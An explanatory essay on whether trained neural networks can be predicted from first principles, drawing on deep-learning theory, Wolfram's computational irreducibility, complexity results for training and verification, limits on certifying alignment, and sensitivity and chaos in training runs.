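# Whether the Behaviour of Trained Neural Networks Can Be Predicted from First Principles

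## What would count as predicting a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights start out random, and the function is useless until it is trained. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

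Developers write every step of that program themselves, but they mostly discover what a network has learned by training it and then testing it. Researchers disagree sharply about how much developers could have worked out beforehand from the design alone, partly because the word "predict" covers several different achievements.

### The ingredients, and why they are not yet a prediction

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run by four components. The architecture specifies which simple operations the network performs on its input, and in what order. The data are the examples it learns from. The objective turns the network's performance on those examples into a single number, the loss, which is high when the outputs are wrong. The learning rule determines how the weights change in response. It is nearly always some version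 of gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. The size of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate, written η.

One should add the seed to these components, meaning the random choices of a particular run, such as the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. Simon and colleagues include the rule for drawing the starting weights in the learning rule, but that rule doesn't determine which weights are drawn. Two runs can share all four components and still end with different networks because their seeds differ.

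Specifying all five determines the outcome, apart from small rounding differences between machines. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write, and anyone running the experiment can record every weight at every step. Physicists had to infer the law of gravity from the movements of planets. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic commentary on the paper, points out that the lowest-level laws of neural network training are already known.

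But an answer can be fixed without anyone knowing it. The phrase "the billionth prime number" picks out exactly one number, yet a reader can understand the phrase without knowing the number. Roberts and Yaida make the same distinction in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), a textbook that borrows its methods from theoretical physics. They say that the code shows how a network computes, but that a theory has to explain why the network ends up computing one particular function rather than another.

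Their account of the difficulty is worth following, because it shows where a calculation gets stuck. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x when the weights are θ, and θ* for the weights after training. One can try to express the trained network as the untrained one plus corrections:

f(x; θ*) = f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) f′ + ½ (θ* − θ)² f″ + …

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights, taken at the start of training. In general this series never ends, and the further the weights travel, the more of its terms one needs. Every term is also random, since each depends on the starting weights, and the terms are statistically entangled with one another. And θ* itself is the product of a long nonlinear process that depends on the starting point, the learning algorithm and every training example. A theorist has to deal with all of this at once, and for an arbitrary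 function it can't be done. The hope is that neural networks are special enough to make it manageable.

### Deriving, extrapolating and running

There are three ways to learn how a training run turns out. The first is to derive the result mathematically from the ingredients. The second is to extrapolate, by fitting a curve to results from smaller networks or from the early part of the run and extending it. The third is to run the training to the end.

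Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts both derivation and extrapolation as prediction, calling the first deductive and the second inductive. That seems fair. The best-known extrapolations in the field are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. They let a company estimate the final loss of an expensive training run before paying for it. These are forecasts, but not from first principles, because the numbers in the curve come from trained networks and nobody has explained why they take the values they do.

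Running the training uses only the ingredients, so on a literal reading it counts as prediction from first principles, just as a derivation does. Meteorologists' simulations of the atmosphere from physical equations count as predictions because they finish before the real weather arrives. A full simulation of a training run is the training run itself, so it costs as much, takes as long and offers no head start. Only a derivation that takes substantially less work than the training it describes should therefore count as prediction from first principles.

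A derivation may use measurements of the data, such as word frequencies or correlations between pixels, because the data are one of its inputs. But it may not be fitted to the trained networks it is meant to predict. In one successful method, theory supplies the rule for how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider, while engineers find the starting value by trial and error on a small model. It would be misleading to classify the whole method as either derived or fitted.

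### A case where everything is predictable

Take a "network" with a single weight w and the loss (a/2)(w − w*)². Here w* is the best value of the weight, and a is the curvature, which says how sharply the loss bends upwards on either side of it. The slope of the loss at w is a(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent replaces w with w − ηa(w − w*). Subtract w* and the new error turns out to be the old error multiplied by (1 − ηa). After t steps, starting from w₀:

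w_t = w* + (1 − ηa)^t (w₀ − w*)

Let a = 2, w* = 3, w₀ = 0 and η = 0.1. Each step then multiplies the error by 0.8, so ten steps shrink it from 3 to about 0.32, leaving the weight at about 2.68. The formula gives this result without running the steps, and it handles a million steps about as easily as ten.

The formula also works when the starting weight is random. Suppose the seed draws the starting weight from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After ten steps, the weights from many seeds form a bell curve centred on 2.68 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The formula gives this whole distribution, but predicting the result for a particular seed requires knowing its starting weight.

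It also predicts when training will fail. The error shrinks only if the factor is between −1 and 1, so a positive learning rate η must be below 2/a, which is 1 in the example. At η = 1, the weight alternates between 0 and 6 forever. At η = 1.1, the factor is −1.2, so each step overshoots by more than the last, and after ten steps the weight is about −15.6.

Someone who had never seen the formula could still extrapolate from the loss at η = 0.1. It falls from 9 to 5.76 to 3.69, each value 0.64 times the one before, so they could forecast the tenth value correctly. But trials at 0.2 and 0.3 would show the loss falling faster still, and a person with only those curves might well conclude that bigger steps are better. They would have no evidence that the loss grows once η exceeds 1. The derivation gives that limit before any trial is run, which is the main reason to want derivations even where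 curve-fitting works well.

Real networks are harder because the curvature differs from one direction in weight space to another and changes as the weights move. Even so, Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the same threshold appears. Gradient descent used the whole dataset at every step, and the largest curvature of the loss, known as the sharpness, climbed during training and then levelled off near 2/η, the limit in the one-weight example. Theorists have a good account of why it stops there, but not yet a quantitative account of why it climbs in realistic networks.

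### What one might want to predict

In the one-weight example, predicting the weight, the behaviour and the loss is nearly the same task, but in a large network these are different tasks and we have to choose among them. The first four rows of the table list targets from finest to coarsest, and the last three do not fit on that scale.

| Target | What a prediction would state | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
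| Exact weights | The final value of every weight in one run | Compare with the run, number by number |
| Output on a given input | The answer that one trained network gives to one question | Put the question to the network |
| Distribution over seeds | How often each outcome occurs when only the seed changes | Train many times |
| Average loss | The typical error over many inputs | Measure it on fresh examples |
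| Learned algorithm | The procedure by which the network reaches its answers | Examine and alter its internals |
| Capability | Whether the network can do a certain kind of task | Test it on that task |
| Goals and off-distribution behaviour | What the model aims at, or does on inputs unlike its training data | Observe it in unfamiliar situations |

Someone who knew a network's exact weights could compute its output on any input, and doing this for every seed would give the distribution of outputs and its average. But one cannot recover the distribution from the average alone, or a particular network's outputs from the distribution. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5 per cent. One fails in a regular way as roads become more winding, and another as fog thickens. Two more depend on both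 conditions in a fairly simple way, and the last two fail in patterns so complicated that there may be no usable rule. A passenger about to cross a foggy mountain pass would learn very little from the average about how the car will perform there.

The remedy proposed there is a second model that predicts, case by case, where the first will succeed. Such a model could be very useful to the passenger. But if it learns from the driving system's record of successes and failures, it comes after training, and its predictions are fitted rather than derived.

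The distribution of trained networks over random seeds is probably the most natural target for theorists. A principal goal of Roberts and Yaida's book is to calculate the probability of each trained function, given the learning algorithm and the training data. This covers everything about the result that does not depend on the particular seed. A theory that correctly predicted that seven runs in ten would reach a given result would be a complete success by this standard, even if it could not predict the result of any single run.

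The learned algorithm does not fit the scale because even exact weights, the finest prediction in the table, would not reveal it. Developers already have every weight of the models they have trained, and they still struggle to say what procedure those weights carry out. Capabilities are also hard to place on the scale, because a model's average loss covers a huge variety of inputs and the ability to do one kind of task may barely change it.

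Goals and off-distribution behaviour are harder still, because the prediction concerns situations that the training data do not represent and that the developers may never have imagined. Nguyen notes that there is no generally reliable way to tell when an input counts as unlike the training data. Without one, nobody can say exactly which cases a prediction covers, which makes the prediction hard to state precisely.

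### What a theory of deep learning would aim at

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious recent case for optimism in a paper published in April 2026. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how things move under forces. They mean a theory that characterises the important properties and statistics of the training process, the network's internal representations, its final weights and its performance.

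Some researchers set seven requirements for a theory that predicts trained networks. It should be fundamental, starting from a description of training itself. Assumptions about how weights behave are acceptable temporarily, but someone must eventually explain them too. The theory should be mathematical and predictive, giving quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check. It should be intuitive and comprehensive, covering training, representations and final weights together. It should be useful, for instance by narrowing the search for good training settings, guiding the choice of data and giving safety work firmer foundations. It should also be humble, meaning that its limits should be stated. They expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks.

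Simon and colleagues want a comprehensive theory, but not a complete one. They think a theory that tracks individual weights in practical systems is almost hopeless, and they don't want one anyway, because a theory as detailed as the network itself would be of little use. They look for coarse-grained quantities, which are averages or summaries over many weights, inputs or runs, and they prefer accurate statements about the average case to guarantees about the worst one. Of the quantities in the table, average loss is therefore well within their programme and exact weights are outside it. They leave a model's goals to a different level of study, closer to psychology.

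Predicting averages instead of individual cases is reasonable, and physicists had great success with the same approach when they predicted pressure without tracking single molecules. But a theory of averages is less useful to anyone worried about rare, serious failures, because it can be right about the average without predicting the exceptions.

The paper's title is rightly in the future tense, because much work remains. Its introduction acknowledges that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and people still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error.

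Critics think even this gives the field too much credit. In *Quick paper review* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer complains that learning mechanics has mostly "retrodicted" phenomena, meaning it has explained results experimenters already had. The reviewer sees little practical benefit apart from rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, and no hope that the programme will recover the algorithm inside any particular network. A follow-up posted a few days later was titled *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

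The objection that these results are retrodictions is the one relevant to prediction, and it is partly justified. A theorist who knows the answer can honestly choose simplifications that lead to it, so even a derivation with no fitted numbers may depend partly on hindsight. Such results are therefore weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance, though far from worthless, particularly when the same derivation later matches networks that its author had never examined. Usefulness is a separate question, because a prediction can be correct even if no engineer cares about what it predicts.

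In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram argues that there will be no general mathematical science of machine learning, because trained networks work by computations that mostly have no simpler description.

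## Computational irreducibility and formal limits on shortcuts

Wolfram's case rests on computational irreducibility, an idea he drew from simple programs called cellular automata, which he has studied since the early 1980s. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on the old values of itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule specifies the new value for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

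Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A solid block of 1s therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, and a cell holds a 1 after t steps exactly when all 2t + 1 cells centred on it held a 1 at the start. One can therefore find its value after a million steps from the starting row, without computing the rows in between. Rule 30 is almost as simple to state, but starting from a single 1 it produces a pattern that looks random, and nobody knows a way to find the value of a distant cell that is substantially faster than computing the intermediate rows.

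A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome substantially faster than running it. Among cellular automata, rule 128 is reducible, and Wolfram thinks rule 30 is irreducible. If training is irreducible too, no derivation from first principles can predict the exact trained network with much less work than training it.

Computational irreducibility is a weaker property than undecidability. A class of questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers all of them correctly, however long it runs. The value of a cell after a million steps of rule 30 is decidable, because one can run all million steps. Whether a pattern will ever die out is undecidable for some automata, since a pattern that is still alive after a billion steps may die later. A training run with a fixed number of steps always ends, so its outcome is decidable even if the computation is irreducible.

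Irreducibility also differs from randomness. Rule 30 is deterministic, and the average of a million coin tosses is easy to predict even though each toss is random. An irreducible process can also be easy to run, even taking only one second, because the definition compares the computation needed to predict a process with the computation needed to run it. Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. Someone who did not know the formula for the one-weight network might think that gradient descent on it was irreducible.

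Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven hypothesis. He writes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the computations performed by people, machines and natural systems are at most equal in sophistication, so a predictor cannot systematically jump ahead of the system it is predicting. He adds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with limited effort, and that science has always concentrated on these.

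In the same essay he describes training a neural network with about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, to see whether it would find shortcuts. The network continued the simple regions of the pattern correctly but got the complicated regions only vaguely right. This is weak evidence of irreducibility, because one network's failure to find a shortcut does little to show that none exists.

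### Wolfram's minimal models of training

For his 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram wanted systems simple enough that he could see everything going on inside them, so he built what he calls rule arrays. A rule array is like a cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step has its own rule instead of sharing one with all the others. The choices of rule act like the weights in a neural network. In his first example, each choice is between rule 4 and rule 146, the pattern starts from a single 1, and the goal is to find an array in which the pattern survives for exactly 50 steps.

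Training is by trial and error. A program picks one position at random, switches its rule, runs the array, and keeps the switch unless the result is further from the goal. Many switches make no difference, but occasionally one makes the pattern live longer, and eventually the lifetime reaches 50. When Wolfram repeated this with different random switches, he got different arrays that reached the goal in apparently unrelated ways. Some needed only a few switches. Most seemed to work by producing a fairly complicated pattern that happened to have the right lifetime.

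He also points out a much simpler solution. A lone 1 stays in place forever under rule 4 but turns into a 0 under rule 146. So one can use rule 4 everywhere except for a single rule 146, placed on the lone 1 at the moment it should disappear. An engineer would build it this way, but the random search normally misses this solution.

Wolfram saw the same thing in several other discrete systems, including arrays of simple logic operations and a stripped-down relative of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. From these experiments he argues roughly as follows:

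1. Training does not construct a mechanism piece by piece. It samples from the enormous space of possible computations until it hits on one that happens to meet the objective.
2. Typical computations in that space are irreducible.
3. So a trained network typically gets its results by an irreducible computation, and nobody can give a general account of how it works.
4. So there will be no general science of machine learning, only pockets of reducibility, which may or may not concern anything we care about.

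Even if all of this is granted, it matters which process is supposed to be irreducible. One pass through a trained network takes a fixed number of operations, usually a fraction of a second's work, so we can run the network if that is the only way to get its answer. Developers want to shortcut training, which can take months, but Wolfram's argument is mostly about the computation inside the finished network. We can know that a network will learn to add without knowing how it will do so. The argument therefore applies mostly to the learned algorithm, and much less to the average loss or to capabilities.

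### Does training sample from the space of computations?

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, whereas random mutation tries random changes and keeps the good ones. Wolfram tried a discrete version of gradient descent that tests every possible single switch and makes the best one. For the lifetime task, starting from a uniform array, this method found what he calls a very "mechanical" path to a solution. For a harder task, in which the array had to compute a numerical function, it got stuck from almost any starting point. The kind of solution in his models therefore depends on the search method, so one can't assume that gradient descent finds the same kind as random mutation.

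Wolfram has some evidence from networks trained by gradient descent. He trained a conventional network with about 100 adjustable numbers, as well as sparser "mesh" networks in which each neuron receives input from at most two others, and their workings looked just as opaque. But he judged this from pictures, and a computation that looks messy in a picture can still follow a clear procedure. For instance, researchers have identified the trigonometric method that some small networks use to add numbers in clock arithmetic. A few examples like this show that gradient descent sometimes finds a mechanism people can understand, but they don't refute a claim about what is typical. Nobody has surveyed enough networks to say how often this happens.

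### Are typical computations irreducible?

There is little proof that irreducibility is typical. Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that rule 110 was the only one of the 256 elementary rules they knew to have been proven irreducible. They derive its irreducibility from its universality, meaning that rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. For the other complex-looking rules, Wolfram relied on numerical experiments and a hypothesis.

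Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such rules become predictable when one ignores some of the detail. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and looked for a summary P, which replaces each block with a single symbol, and a second automaton B that correctly updates the summaries. For any three neighbouring blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃ of the original automaton A, they required

P(A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

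The left side is the result of running the original for N steps and then summarising the middle block. The right side is the result of summarising first and then running B for a single step. If the two sides always agree, B predicts the summary exactly, and there is no need to simulate the details.

Rule 146, one of the two in Wolfram's array, produces seemingly random patterns, but one feature of them is easy to predict. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood was 111, 100 or 001. Three 1s in a row can therefore appear only where there were five in a row one step earlier, and nine in a row three steps earlier. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block "full" if all its cells are 1. A block is full after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full before. This means full blocks follow rule 128, for which we already have a formula,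 so we can immediately calculate whether a given block will be full after three million steps of rule 146.

The prediction is exact but of limited value. In a random starting row, the probability that nine given cells are all 1 is 1 in 512, and for the fifteen cells that matter after six steps it is 1 in 32,768. So the formula soon gives "not full" almost everywhere, with no information about the intricate pattern that remains. It would also be useless for Wolfram's task, which starts from a single 1 and mixes two rules.

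Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and other symmetric counterparts. Rule 154 is simple under Wolfram's classification, so the method can fail even on rules that do not look complicated. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not say whether the exceptions were due to limited computing power or to something deeper.

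Rule 110, the one proven case, was among the 240, but its reduction to a simple rule is trivial. The rule never generates the block 01010, so if the summary is 1 for that block and 0 for every other, the summary is 0 everywhere from the first coarse step onwards. *Prediction* (2010) therefore overstates this result when it describes rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable under coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld give a less trivial, though artificial, example in which each cell carries two symbols, one updated by rule 110 and the other by rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the second symbol alone is easy to predict.

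Finding a good summary may take a lot of computation. There are 2^(2^N) ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to every possible block of N cells, which for blocks of seven is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) developed a search that discards unworkable assignments early, and ran it on a laptop for all elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, none of which needed blocks of seven. They found none for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been unable to coarse-grain, and there is still no general method for proving that a rule has no coarse-grained version at any block size.

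All of this, like the case of gas pressure, weakens the argument that a system must be unpredictable because its details are irreducible. Wolfram accepts this and mentions the smooth training curves of large networks as a likely pocket of reducibility. He doubts only whether such regularities reveal anything about how the network processes information.

That brings him closer than his "no general science" slogan suggests to Simon and colleagues, who also look for coarse-grained quantities. The two sides disagree about whether the predictable quantities will be the important ones, and no general principle about computation can settle that.

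### What mathematicians have proved about networks

Cellular automata are only analogies for neural networks, but some theorems are about the networks themselves. Most of these theorems concern how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

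The theorem closest to irreducibility is in Abbe and Sandon (2020), *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. It concerns stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at each step, and in this case only one. If some efficient algorithm, of any kind, can learn a family of functions from examples, then a network of polynomial size with suitable starting weights can learn the same family almost as accurately under stochastic gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon choose starting weights that make training emulate the other algorithm.

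Training is therefore universal in much the same way as rule 110. A shortcut that worked for every architecture and every set of starting weights, and saved more work than the emulation adds, would speed up every efficient learning algorithm, which is hard to believe. But Abbe and Sandon construct their starting weights carefully, whereas developers draw theirs at random from a simple distribution. The theorem does not imply that a randomly initialised network emulates anything complicated.

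In the same work Abbe and Sandon also prove that some training will fail, and this is an actual first-principles prediction. Take inputs made of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Nature secretly picks some of the positions, and the right answer is the product of the numbers at those positions. This is called a parity function. Knowing one parity function is no help in guessing another, because on random inputs any two of them agree exactly half the time. Abbe and Sandon measure how well a typical function in a family predicts another by a quantity C, the cross-predictability, and derive a lower bound on the error of a network trained with noisy gradients:

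error ≥ ½ − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^¼

Here m is the number of examples used at each step, σ is the amount of noise, and J is the total size of the gradients if the network were trained on random labels. If every subset of 100 positions is equally likely, C is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and its fourth root is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With very large m, the network does better than chance by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times J/σ. For networks of reasonable size trained for a reasonable time, J/σ is far too small to compensate. With m = 1, the bracket exceeds 1 and the bound is useless, which is consistent with the universality of training on single examples.

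So formal limits on learning can make training more predictable. A theorist can know, without running this training or fitting anything to a trained network, that it will fail.

Other results concern the best possible weights. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) considers whether, given an architecture, some data and a threshold, any weights bring the total error down to the threshold. It proves that deciding this is exactly as hard, up to polynomial factors, as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems can be very hard to solve. For example, when the paper was written, mathematicians knew only that the smallest square that holds eleven unit squares without overlap has a side between about 3.788 and 3.878.

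∃ℝ-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, whose proposed solutions can be checked efficiently but which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is this hard even for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. They chose an especially difficult pattern of connections, required the exact optimum and assumed perfectly precise arithmetic, so they call the result an "indication" of practical difficulty and not an "ultimate truth". *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to networks with every connection between neighbouring layers. Researchers are still working out which cases are easier, as in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026).

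These hardness theorems imply, given standard conjectures, that efficient training must miss the optimum in some cases. They do not directly show how hard it is to predict where training ends up. Gradient descent stops after a limited number of steps, at weights that need not be near the best ones. In the one-weight example, the weight is still well short of the optimum after ten steps, but we can calculate its value exactly.

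*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers trained networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It proves that deciding whether such a network satisfies a stated property for every input in some range is NP-complete, even for simple properties. The difficulty comes from not knowing which ReLUs are switched on. If we knew, the network would be linear and easy to analyse, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

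Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Suppose a perfect checker for harmful behaviour existed. Given any program, one could write a second that simulates the first in isolation until it finishes and then does something harmful. The second program is harmful exactly when the first eventually stops, so the checker would reveal whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

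The theorem applies only to Turing-complete systems, which can perform any computation if given unlimited time and memory. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers is not Turing-complete, because it stops after a fixed number of operations. Its inputs are also stored with finite precision, so there are only finitely many to check. A language model that could write and reread notes forever would come closer to being Turing-complete. Real models have limits on length and memory, so questions about them are decidable in principle, though checking every case might take longer than the age of the universe.

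### Worst cases and typical cases

Results like NP-completeness describe the worst case. Assuming the standard conjectures, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare or bizarre. Katz and colleagues make this point too, and they built a program that often avoids the hard cases. It lets ReLUs temporarily take inconsistent values, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and considers the on and off cases separately only when repair isn't enough. Many of the ReLUs turn out to be irrelevant to the property being checked. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to image-processing networks, also notes that splitting into cases is often unnecessary.

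"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests a verification program on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off states. The program still proved useful properties, for example that a network would always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was sufficiently far away. These networks are tiny by current standards, however, and "sufficiently far away" is much easier to define than "harmful".

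Defenders of the limits reply that safety often depends on the worst case. Rare failures still matter when an attacker is looking for the inputs on which a check fails. They also matter at scale, since a failure that happens once in a million uses will happen a thousand times a day in a system with a billion daily uses. These replies seem right about guarantees, but they are much weaker evidence that one can't predict how a system will usually behave or how often it will fail.

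Another reply is that some hardness results are about typical cases. Abbe and Sandon's bound on parity functions, for example, averages over the functions in the family. Wolfram's claim is also about typical cases, so if he could prove it, pointing out that worst cases are rare would not refute it. But it is a hypothesis supported by small experiments, and the theorems that people cite alongside it don't prove it.

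Wolfram also argues that if we want to know in advance what a system will do, we have to make it reducible, and then it can't use the full power of computation. This is partly right, since a system restricted to easily predictable computations can't do some things. But most useful tasks may not need the excluded computations, and a system that can carry out an irreducible computation isn't necessarily irreducible in every respect. A laptop can run rule 110, for example, but its owner can still be confident that the calculator app will give 4 for 2 + 2.

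### From theorems to AI alignment

Several recent authors have applied these results to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The most careful is probably Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that deciding whether a system meets a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for ordinary feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. He also cites work by Bergsträßer and colleagues showing that verifying even simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

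Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. His conclusion that nobody will build a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions is reasonable, but his title goes much further. Being unable to prove that a system is aligned is different from being unable to align it, just as a person can be honest without anyone being able to prove it.

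Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but that program can be different for each checker, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular AI system. For a single system and a precise yes-or-no question, a program that just prints the right answer is a perfect checker for that case, though knowing which answer is right takes evidence or a proof about the system. Developers also don't need to verify arbitrary programs if they can design one that is easy to verify, although nobody has shown how to do this for a system as capable as a current language model.

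Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, go further and call full alignment mathematically impossible. They start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system has true statements it can't prove if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. They argue that a generally intelligent system must be computationally universal, so it will run into unprovable statements and have to fall back on heuristics or outside data, which may make its behaviour unpredictable. They conclude that no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee alignment.

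This argument does not work. Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove, not how a machine acts. A system that can't prove a statement may do nothing or ask somebody, and its designers may be able to prove that it will. Universality doesn't support the argument either, because a universal computer can run a harmless program. At most, these premises imply that no method answers every question about every such system, which is Rice's theorem again.

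*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that no AI agent can work out in general how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. The argument combines Gödel's theorem with chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly sketches a proof and describes the connection to language models as "illustrative rather than empirical". Here too, the limit applies to a method that would have to work for arbitrary environments, so an agent might still know how far ahead it can predict reliably in a particular one. Unlike Gödel's theorem, chaos can be measured in an actual training run.

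## Chaos in the path of training

A process is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially while the process stays within a limited range. The limited range matters because two runs can also separate exponentially when both are easy to predict. In the one-weight example, this happens when the learning rate is too large and both runs grow without limit.

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast the differences grow. If two runs start a tiny distance d(0) apart, then for as long as the gap stays small,

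d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

The gap doubles at every step if λ is about 0.69 and halves if λ is about −0.69. When λ is positive, measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only a fixed number of steps.

Chaos concerns how precisely one must know the starting point to predict a process. It is easy to confuse with irreducibility, which concerns how much computation the prediction takes. A chaotic process can still have a formula that gives its later states without computing the steps in between.

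### A chaotic training run with an exact formula

Take a single weight w and the loss L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4. It has two best weights, 1 and −1, with a hump between them at 0. The slope is w³ − w, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with

(1 + η)w − ηw³

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses the same loss to show how gradient descent becomes chaotic as the learning rate rises.

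At η = 0.3, a run that starts at 0.5 approaches 1 steadily, reaching about 0.91 after four steps and 0.997 after eight. Close to 1, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.4, so λ is about −0.92 and neighbouring runs converge.

At η = 2 the rule becomes w → 3w − 2w³. Any starting weight between −√2 and √2 can be written as √2 sin θ, and the identity sin 3θ = 3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ then shows that each step simply triples the angle. After t steps,

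w_t = √2 sin(3^t θ₀)

Any error in the angle also triples at each step, so λ = ln 3, or about 1.1. An error of one millionth grows to 0.06 after ten steps and to 1.6 after thirteen, by which point the forecast is worthless. Knowing the angle a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about six steps.

But someone who knows the starting weight exactly can calculate the weight after a million steps without computing the weights in between, so this run is not irreducible. They would need the starting angle to about half a million decimal places, but computing all million steps to the same accuracy would take far more work.

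The average loss is even easier to predict. At angle θ the loss is cos²(2θ)/4. From almost any starting point in the range, repeated tripling spreads the angles evenly around the circle, where cos² averages one half, so the long-run average loss is exactly 1/8. There are exceptions, such as a run that starts at exactly 1 and stays there with a loss of 0. For typical starting points, though, a forecaster who cannot predict the weight at step 50 can still predict the long-run average loss, and that training at this learning rate will never settle at the best loss.

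### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive real networks are to small changes during training. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy very slightly, and trained both to the end. Both received the same examples in the same order, and every other random choice was identical, so any difference at the end had to come from the alteration.

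One of their measures is the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line from one network's final weights to the other's. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks are in the same valley of the loss, and if it rises in between, they have ended up in different valleys.

Most of the experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copy to a different valley. Kwok and colleagues tested whether the two networks were the same except for the order of their neurons, which doesn't affect what a network computes. They used an algorithm to match the neurons, but the barriers did not shrink. A better algorithm might have succeeded, though they think this is unlikely. The networks' internal representations also differed.

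The sensitivity faded quickly. The same alterations produced much smaller barriers when made only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10 per cent of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

The learning rate rose gradually over the first 2 per cent of training, so it was still low when most of the sensitivity disappeared. Whatever amplifies the earliest alterations must therefore act while the steps are small. Oversized steps may still be part of the explanation, since raising the learning rate more slowly made training more stable, but they are probably not all of it. Larger batches and a wider, shallower network also helped, but even a wide network whose learning rate rose slowly remained sensitive at the very beginning.

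Networks already trained on one task were usually far more stable when training continued on another, but there were exceptions among language models. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million training steps, and trained each further on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most training had the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when they trained OLMo, a more modern language model, on mathematics problems. So longer training does not always make a network more stable.

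### Whether "chaotic" is the right word

The paper's abstract puts "chaotic" in quotation marks, which seems wise because Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth during training and did not find it, either in the distance between the weights or in the barriers. The growth curves were also nearly the same whatever the size of the original change. If every gap had grown by the same factor, a change ten times as large would have produced a gap ten times as large.

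One possible explanation is a burst of exponential growth too short to show up in curves covering the whole run. In the cubic example, an observer who looked only after the first thirteen steps could not tell whether the initial gap had been a millionth or a thousandth.

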